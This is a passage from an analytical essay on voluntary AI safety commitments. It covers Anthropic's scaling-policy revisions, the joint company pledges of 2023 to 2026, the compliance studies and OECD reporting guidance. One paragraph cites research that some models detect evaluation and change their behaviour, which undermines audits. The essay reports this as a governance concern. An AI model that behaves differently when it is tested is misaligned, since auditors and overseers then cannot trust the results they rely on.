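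The next two revisions were smaller. In March 2025 Anthropic divided that threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It also dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard, the stricter level of protection it was preparing, had to guard against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This made the standard easier to meet, while the text stayed about as precise as before.

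### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic kept its central promise through all these revisions. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The obligation was strong, but the standard was imprecise because Anthropic decided what was acceptable.

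The policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later the company published version 3.0 of its framework, a complete rewrite.

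Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic has promised to delay a model only in two situations, and only if the model is "highly capable", meaning it crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
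2. **Every relevant competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

If Anthropic has three close competitors and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

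Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The main one is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, so it loosened the promise in response to pressure it expected. The second reason is that it could not specify the right tests and safeguards far in advance, and had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

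The rewrite made some parts of the policy more precise and others less so.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Precision | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with an exception for competition | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Clearer conditions, same reliance on judgement | Lower |
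| Safeguards for more capable models | Security and deployment standards | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the industry | Lower | Lower |
| Improving protections | No roadmap | A public roadmap with dated goals | Higher | Weak: "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months | Higher | Firm |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much work greater precision can take. Version 3.0 of its framework referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or twice as productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. Its example is a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years of progress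 in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), which doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that it is crossed only if overall AI progress accelerates. For example, if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its earlier rate, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. The revision makes the definition clearer and somewhat harder to meet. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

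Google DeepMind had made its definition of the same danger less exact by removing the doubling and the dates. Anthropic may have been able to adopt a more exact definition because less now depends on it. Crossing the old threshold would have required specified safeguards, whereas crossing the new one requires outside review if Anthropic has removed important information from its public report, and a delay only if competitors are in a certain position.

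### Dated goals and risk reports

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the most testable statements in the new system. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal to be at least as good by 1 January 2027 at finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal.

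According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bug bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company had also completed two other goals by April. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them succeed, but Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

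This is some evidence that a company will put precise goals into practice even when they are not binding. But Anthropic chose goals that it thought it could achieve, and it graded the results itself. If it had missed the deadline, it would have had to say so, but not to delay a model. The policy also allows Anthropic to change its goals, although the company promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. The roadmap is therefore a test of whether publicity is enough to make a company do useful work on time, but not of whether the company would give up revenue.

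Anthropic has also begun publishing the risk reports it promised. The first appeared in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on the risk that the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It divides the case for safety into separate claims and lists ways each could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. This is less precise than a numerical threshold, but it lets critics identify which step of the argument they reject.

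Outsiders gained a little authority over these reports during 2026. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their criticisms if they do not reveal confidential information. In the terms of Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, delegation rose slightly while the obligation to hold back a model fell.

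### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke a commitment people had relied on. In this view, the old exception for competition read like an emergency measure, whereas under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, even if its contribution to the risk is large. The post also argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should make that clear from the beginning, and that breaking the commitment makes future agreements harder because other companies and governments have less reason to believe Anthropic's promises.

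This criticism does not imply that Anthropic should have paused. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for having made the promise. thezvi also credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, before it reached a point where it would have had to break the old rule.

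Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, believes that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The company presents the rewrite as part of its plan to keep updating the policy as it learns. Its argument about collective action is a serious reason not to pause alone, especially if a less careful developer would take the lead. It is a weaker defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because competition between AI developers was already well known in 2023. Anthropic also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That description leaves out the previous version's exception for competitors.

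Habryka's position seems the most convincing. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, so replacing it with a weaker but honest one can be an improvement. But the replacement also shows that the original was a weak guarantee to others, since Anthropic could remove it with its own board's approval. thezvi goes too far in concluding that only statements of intent remain, because Anthropic still makes firm promises about reports, whistleblowers and annual reviews, though it can keep most of these without falling behind a competitor.

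*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and risk reports as gains in transparency, although both rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. The paper prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. Its main concern is that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little need for such an excuse, because both had already added provisions about competitors' behaviour to their frameworks in 2025.

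## Who signs and keeps joint AI safety commitments

A company that fears being overtaken by a careless competitor has reason to prefer a joint commitment, because the competitor makes the same promise. AI companies have accepted several since 2023, with hosts as different as the White House and King Charles III. Companies have accepted these commitments readily, but the most thorough study of compliance found public evidence for only about half of what they had promised, and later texts have seldom made earlier promises more exact.

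| Text | Length | Most specific promise | Who checks | Who accepted it | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 8 commitments, 3 pages | Test major new models for a list of named risks | Nobody, though companies promise public reports | 16 companies by July 2024 | xAI |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 8 commitments | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No common checker, but anyone can read the frameworks | 16 companies at first | Apple |
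| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | 4 layers of controls, 1 page plus signatures | Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the company's controls | The auditor and a committee of the board | 6 companies | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | 10 principles | Leave decisions to kill or convict to humans | Nobody | No signatures, but 6 companies took part in the drafting | Meta, xAI |

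A fifth text, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, attracted ten companies and six states, but not Google or Meta. In the full name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" is just President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

### Which companies accepted which texts

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the signatories of the 2023 commitments and the original signatories in Seoul. Nine companies are on both lists. Only four of those nine (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed the 2026 accord, as did Nvidia and xAI.

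Amazon and Microsoft signed joint commitments in 2023 and 2024 but did not sign the 2026 accord. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive both attended the White House meeting that produced it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies later helped draft the Dumfries principles, which involve no audit. The accord's audit may have deterred them, but there are other possible explanations, such as the White House asking only some of its guests to sign.

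Who hosts an agreement may affect which companies sign it as much as the wording does. Google and Meta signed the accord in Washington but were not among the signatories of the Paris Call six weeks later. Google then helped with the British principles, while Meta was not among the companies reported to have taken part.

It is hard to define what counts as signing the Dumfries principles. They came out of confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran after a meeting in September, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) relays a BBC report that the companies agreed to the principles, but adds that none has formally signed them. Royal sources apparently regard the companies as having shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the launch. Without signatures, a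 company that changes its mind has nothing to withdraw from, so nobody will be able to tell whether adoption has lasted.

The White House changed the 2023 commitments while companies were still joining, which is rare for a joint text. In July, when the first seven companies signed, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, such as GPT-4. In September, when eight more signed, the White House extended them to any model more powerful than its own developer's previous best. For example, if the industry's best model scores 90 on some scale and a company's own best scores 60, only the September wording would cover a new model from that company that scores 70.

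The new wording was about as precise as the old and stricter for companies behind the frontier, yet eight of those companies signed. This is only weak evidence that stricter wording doesn't deter companies from signing, because there would be no record of a company that declined, and those that signed knew that nobody had arranged to check whether they complied.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

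To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' text. A company got a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not use press reports or leaks, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. About half of the final scores were points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published. If two careful readers disagree on about a quarter of the scores, the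 text of the commitments is a poor basis for accusing a company of breaking them.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41. This is nearly the same finding as the one about early signatories, because the forum's six members were six of the first seven to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. Sharing information through the forum can also earn a member two of the rubric's thirty points, which would account for at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups.

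Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments suited what they were already doing. If so, the scores measure how well the text described each company's existing practice, and signing may have changed little. The study could not compare what companies did with what they would have done without signing, the comparison needed to measure depth as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define it.

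The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The two differ because the text counts Palantir among the eleven zeros, while the table of scores gives it 100 per cent. The lower average is probably right, since the paper also says that no company got full marks on this commitment.

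### Did companies keep specific promises better?

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Their scores allow a rough test of whether companies were better at keeping the more specific promises, although the study was not designed for this.

They single out four promises as exceptionally broad: to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Companies earned 35 of the 64 available points on these, or 55 per cent, slightly better than the 46 per cent they earned on the other promises. The second figure excludes watermarking, where companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

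A vague promise is hard to break, so this doesn't mean that vagueness helped companies keep their word. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

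By contrast, the researchers could check the promise to test models for a list of named risks against the evidence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for this commitment. Amazon described repeated rounds of testing but did not get it, because nothing showed that it had tested for self-replication or for the effects of connecting models to other systems and tools. If the commitment had been to "test for important risks", Amazon would probably have got the point without doing anything differently.

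The rubric also gives higher scores to promises that leave public evidence when kept. Suppose eight of ten companies keep a promise to publish a report, and eight keep a promise to guard their model weights, but only two of the companies guarding their weights have publicly described their security. The rubric would give 80 per cent for reporting and 20 per cent for security, even though eight companies kept each promise.

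A similar problem may have lowered the scores for weight security, since a company that describes its defences in full could help a thief. Anthropic's published policy described access controls, but the company got no point for restricting access to model weights because the policy did not specifically mention weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

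The promises about public reporting offer a fairer comparison, because publishing was itself what the companies had promised. If a company published nothing, it did not keep the promise. Counting the points in the study's score table gives the following:

| What companies promised to report | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
| Uses it is unsuitable for | 15 |
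| Its limitations | 12 |
| Uses it is suitable for | 12 |
| Its effects on societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

These promises come from a single commitment and are about equally specific, yet the share of companies that kept each one ranges from all to fewer than a third. Companies have less to gain from publishing the items lower in the table. Reporting a model's capabilities can help promote it, while the results of adversarial testing could embarrass the company or give attackers ideas. Amazon, for example, said it had used several kinds of red-teaming but did not disclose the results.

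The text let companies withhold safety evaluations that would be irresponsible to publish, which could excuse some of their low scores on publishing them. The phrase on adversarial testing has no such exception, and companies scored no better on it. On this evidence, a company's own interest predicts compliance better than precise wording does. Precise wording mainly helped outsiders see where companies had fallen short.

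### The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. In them, each company was to turn a general promise about unacceptable risk into its own thresholds and safeguards.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR counts six organisations that accepted the commitments but had not published one. These may not be the other six original signatories, because METR's count may include organisations that joined after the summit. All six had missed the deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft.

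Even ten out of sixteen somewhat overstates the effect of the promise, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already met this part of the commitment by publishing frameworks in 2023, before they signed it. Eight of the other fourteen have published one. The Seoul text may have prompted some of these, but several companies might have written a framework anyway as their models improved or as customers and governments began to ask for one.

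The missing frameworks are the clearest sign among these commitments that adoption can fall when companies have to be precise. The loss is easy to overlook because a company that never writes its framework remains a signatory. The reasons companies didn't write one are less clear. A developer far from the frontier may have seen little reason to spend months on thresholds its models would not reach for years. It may also have signed mainly to please its hosts. In either case, publishing would have demanded little, since companies could choose their own thresholds and, as later revisions show, loosen them afterwards.

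### Whether later texts refine earlier ones

If joint commitments were becoming more precise, each new text would define something the last one left open. The Seoul commitments did this to some extent. The 2023 text named risks to test for but did not specify what results would require a company to act, and the Seoul text asked companies to decide that.

In 2024 the White House secured commitments to combat image-based sexual abuse that assigned different obligations to Meta and Microsoft, which operate different platforms. Wang and colleagues regard this as an improvement on the uniform text of the 2023 commitments. But specific commitments are easier to write for image-based sexual abuse, which is a much narrower problem than frontier safety.

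The 2026 accord mostly starts over instead of building on the 2023 text. It requires controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The auditor and the committee are additions, because the 2023 text had no general arrangement for checking compliance. The accord also requires companies to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which Infosecurity Magazine connects to recent incidents at three of the signatories.

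But the four layers contain no capability threshold and no point at which a company must hold back a model. If an auditor finds a problem, the company must "remediate" it, which could mean withdrawing the model or adjusting a filter. Under the accord, auditors and internal teams report to the board committee, whereas the 2023 text promised public reports. An outsider who repeated Wang and colleagues' study using the accord could find little to score, even if every company hired an excellent auditor.

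The signatories' earlier promises still stand under the accord. Across these texts, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have now agreed to tests for named risks, a published framework and an outside audit. Together, these commitments come closer to a complete policy than any one of the texts does. Somebody would have to connect them, for instance by having the auditor check the thresholds in the company's own framework. Anthropic maintains a public page showing what it has done about its various commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

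The Dumfries principles are even more general, but they name biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems as subjects for absolute limits. They leave those limits to international agreement, as Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports. The Seoul commitments made companies responsible for setting limits but did not specify which dangers the limits should cover.

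Elsewhere the principles contain little that an auditor could test. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line giving developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court might eventually define "proportionate", but none has been asked to. The Ditchley Foundation did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and the King himself said the principles could never be the final word. The British government hopes to lead a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where detailed limits would fit better.

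Politics probably explains the repeated return to general wording. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the 2023 text as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation, which might have supplied the missing definitions. A later administration rescinded the order, and Congress has not agreed on a law. The commitments remained in place, but the new administration had little reason to promote or refine its predecessor's text when it could announce its own.

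### Shared limits and the promised standards

Critics of the 2026 texts object to self-policing in general and to the lack of common limits. The policy scholar Alex Pascal, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stuart Russell, who leads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep deciding alone what happens.

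The lack of common limits matters most for the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do.

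Suppose one company designs a filter to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and it blocks 97. Another designs its filter to block 80 per cent and it blocks 85. An auditor could fail the first company and pass the second, although the first company's model is much safer. Such audits might encourage companies to aim lower, but they would still be useful for catching controls that do not work at all.

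According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, some recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. Even under common limits, an auditor could therefore apply an exact test correctly and still get a misleading result.

Defenders of the accord can reply that its signatories agreed to develop the missing standards together, in regular meetings to "establish standards and best practices". According to the text, it may also make sense to turn its measures into law later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but concedes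 that other questions remain open.

This defence fits Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law, in which parties begin with general terms and commit to details once they have learned more. The approach also has a practical advantage over outside rules, because the companies know their own systems best. However, the defence holds only if the standards appear and require more than the least careful signatory already does.

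The companies had taken only a small step in that direction by early December. They had accepted the deadlines for auditors and "minimum internal standards" described earlier. According to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they also agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams and announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls. These are dated plans for standards, and the statement did not set out a shared test or limit.

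"Minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or a separate document inside each. The word "internal" suggests the latter, which would let each company set its own limits, much as the Seoul commitments did. The December wording was also looser in places. The accord had described the auditor's task as assessing specific controls, but the December version, according to CNA, was to "monitor model safety".

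Even a common standard might not be public. The White House met with AI companies in August 2026 to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but the resulting rulebook stayed private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It is reasonable to keep some details secret, such as the exact questions in a test for biological weapons, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. But the companies could still publish the score at which every signatory must hold back a model.

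## Whether explanatory guidance narrows vague commitments

The parties to a joint text seldom reopen it, and the White House accord of 2026 was mostly a fresh start rather than a refinement of the 2023 promises. A less drastic option is to leave the text alone and publish guidance on what its words mean. Drafters have often skipped this step, and only about 30 per cent of the 634 nonbinding AI programmes from 2001 to 2019 in the database accompanying Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* publicly mention any means of implementation or enforcement. More recent AI guidance has not visibly driven many supporters away from the underlying texts. The evidence that it gets companies to describe their practices is stronger than the evidence that it changes those practices.

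### How guidance narrows a text that nobody reopens

Suppose twelve companies have promised to take "appropriate measures" to test their models, and none of them wants to renegotiate. An outside body could still narrow the promise in four steps, although a company could resist at each step.

1. **Define the phrase.** The body explains that "appropriate" testing means testing before release, by people who did not build the model. A company can reply that this is only the body's opinion, much as banks did with the interpretation guide of the Race to Zero climate campaign.
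2. **List acceptable practices.** The body names an attack by an outside red team, a trial with novices and a standard benchmark as ways to meet the definition. A company can pick the cheapest, or argue that its own method is just as good.
3. **Turn the list into questions.** The body asks each company which practices it used on its latest model and what it found. A company can ignore the questions, answer in generalities or write "not applicable".
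4. **Let readers compare the answers.** The body publishes them together, and readers learn that nine companies used outside testers. The other three can object to the comparison, decline to report next year or simply carry on as before.

The wording of the companies' promise has not changed, but the three now have a harder time claiming that outside testing is impractical, since nine of their competitors do it. This pressure depends on somebody reading the answers and caring about them.

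Guidance can also weaken a commitment. If the strictest signatory had interpreted "appropriate" testing as tests by two independent laboratories, guidance that defines it as tests by only one would let that signatory justify doing less.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The Hiroshima code has gone through more of these steps than any other joint AI text. The G7 governments called on developers to take "appropriate measures" against risk and to ensure their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but did not define either phrase. They also promised to develop tools to monitor what organisations did.

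The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned the code's eleven actions into a questionnaire. It piloted the questionnaire in 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024) and opened it to everyone in February 2025. According to Tokyo College's (2026) summary of a meeting, one speaker said the aim was to have companies "effectively" observe the code. The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026.

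Together, the OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, and its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* show what happened to three of the code's phrases.

| Wording of the code, 2023 | What the OECD asked in 2025 | What the OECD asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" | How the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | How it defines the thresholds at which severe risks may be "unreasonable" |
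| Testing "should take place in secure environments" | When it does so, "if at all, and how" | Which of 15 listed security measures it uses |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities should be open to "a diverse set of stakeholders" | Whether its channels are open to such a set | Which of 12 listed groups have access, and whether they always have it |

The questions have become much more exact. In 2025, a company could answer the question about stakeholders with little more than a yes. It now has to indicate whether users, researchers, independent auditors and others can contact it, so readers can see which groups are left out.

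The question about "unreasonable" risk changed the most. In 2025 the OECD mentioned the term only as an example, but in 2026 it asked for thresholds. The OECD explains in a footnote that these can be capability thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary, or thresholds based on how severe, widespread and reversible a harm is.

However, an organisation with no formal thresholds may describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes. A company could truthfully answer that its board considers each severe risk case by case. That answer would be acceptable but would leave "unreasonable" as vague as it was in 2023. Organisations can also describe the security of their testing "at the level of detail they consider appropriate", which restores the discretion that the list of 15 measures seemed to remove.

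The questionnaire has therefore become more precise about what companies should disclose, but it has added few requirements for how they act. A company that has never set a threshold can say so without having to set one.

The OECD has little authority over the answers. Under its first-round rules, it checked that organisations had answered every question and that their links worked, but it did not assess the substance. It now warns readers that it does not review or verify reports before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. In the earlier rules, the OECD also wrote that organisations "must" complete the questionnaire every year, but in announcing the new version, it only invited them to update their reports annually (OECD, 2026).

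### Who has reported

The more exact questions do not appear to have reduced participation. The OECD's list contains 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 published in October and November 2026. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no new report on the list at the end of November. Some may only be late, because five of the nine had pledged in May to use the new version.

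Such pledges have been a poor guide to practice so far. More than 50 organisations made one when the OECD launched version 2.0, but six months later only about 20 of them had published a report, even though reporting consists of filling in a form.

The increase from 25 to 35 also probably reflects recruitment more than wording. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, and no French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Most of the newcomers are not frontier developers. They include RATP, a public transport operator, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere is the only newcomer that was also an original signatory in Seoul.

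There are no comparable figures from before February 2025 because there were no reports then. It is therefore unclear whether the questionnaire attracted new followers to the code or only made existing ones visible.

### Why companies answer, and why they don't

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), most of whom had drafted their company's answers. The organisations' reasons for reporting varied widely. Some wanted the G7 and the OECD to see them as leaders, or hoped to influence regulators who were writing new rules. Companies that sell to other businesses had their clients in mind, since clients can use a report when they choose a supplier. Many also valued preparing the answers because it got departments to coordinate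 and helped teams build a shared understanding.

Many interviewees found the questions hard to interpret. They did not know how much detail to give, or whether to write about a particular model or the whole company. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to their own departments. This kind of uncertainty can make a loosely worded programme less attractive than a clear one. But some interviewees thought the ambiguity had helped, because the broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let companies report on small models and AI agents as these became more important.

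*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models and ten did some of both. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. A buyer comparing two companies could learn that both tested their models, but usually not which had tested more thoroughly.

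Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy without explaining it. They recommended mixing structured and open questions and distinguishing between developers and the firms that deploy their models. Version 2.0 does both. It is too early to know whether companies' answers have improved accordingly.

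The reasons for not taking part are less well documented because everyone Ema and colleagues interviewed had already reported. Bogen and colleagues tried to fill this gap by surveying outsiders as well. About half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness across the industry may well be lower. They also heard that small firms lacked the time or policy knowledge to take part, and that some specialised firms thought the questionnaire was for foundation model developers.

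Some organisations knew about the questionnaire but did not report. Seventeen joined the task force that helped develop the original version, and fewer than half of them had reported by January 2026. Meta was in the task force but does not appear on the OECD's list for either year. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may be reluctant to support closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

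Companies openly resisted comparison at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could weaken the incentive to report, and that companies might work on their scores at the expense of real transparency. That concern is reasonable for a single score, especially one that treats a telecoms operator and a frontier developer alike. But guidance gets most of its force from comparison, so a company that will answer questions only if nobody grades the answers has accepted much less than its presence on a list of participants suggests.

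### Guidance from NIST and Canada

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on listing practices. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #12* summarises "Manage" as "prioritise and act on risks based on their projected impact", which could describe almost any response to a risk. NIST therefore publishes a playbook of suggested actions for each function, and in 2024 it added a profile with actions specific to generative AI.

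These documents make it harder to confuse managing a risk with merely mentioning it. They do little to limit what a company may decide, because organisations choose the suggested actions that suit their needs and interests, and NIST lets each one decide how much risk to accept. A company could follow every action in the playbook, document an extremely high tolerance for risk and release a dangerous model.

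Nobody signs the NIST framework, so it has no membership that could rise or fall when NIST publishes more detailed guidance. Its influence is most visible in guidance from other organizations. The OECD cites it as an example of an external framework that companies can use to classify risks, and Australia's government drew on both the framework and the generative AI profile for its own advice. This shows that people who draft guidance find NIST's vocabulary useful. It is weaker evidence that companies follow the framework, because they can report using it after borrowing a few of its definitions.

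Canada's case is closer to the four steps, because it began with a text that companies sign. The government launched in September 2023 a voluntary code for advanced generative AI that included a commitment to assess "reasonably foreseeable" harms. In March 2025 it published an implementation guide for managers of AI systems, the organisations that put a system into operation. The guide can help a bank decide what to check before it gives customers a chatbot, but it is less useful for narrowing what the chatbot's developer promised. The number of signatories would be a poor measure of the guide's success, since a company can sign the code without following the guide.

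### Descriptions of common practice

Guidance can also describe what companies already do. The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks were intolerable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts the resulting definitions side by side, with extracts from twelve companies' frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published technical reports on similar subjects, such as how its members assess capabilities and set thresholds.

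Guidance that describes how most companies use a phrase can narrow its meaning without telling them what to do. If eleven of twelve frameworks had a threshold for biological weapons, the twelfth company would struggle to argue that "intolerable risk" didn't include such weapons. Companies may also accept such a description more readily than an outsider's definition, because it uses their own words.

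Guidance based on common practice can become looser as well as stricter, because it follows what developers do. When xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, they also changed what a survey of common practice would find. If most developers dropped their numerical thresholds, an accurate report would show that having none was normal. The Frontier Model Forum is also funded by the companies whose practice it describes. It has better access to the details than an outsider, but little reason to single out a member that does less than the others.

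The effect on adoption is hard to estimate. The number of published frameworks grew from one in September 2023 to twelve in December 2025, but the Seoul deadline fell in the middle of that period and probably caused more of the growth than any report did. The descriptions may have made it easier for latecomers to write a framework by giving them examples to copy. This would have increased the number of frameworks without necessarily making them more demanding.

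### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

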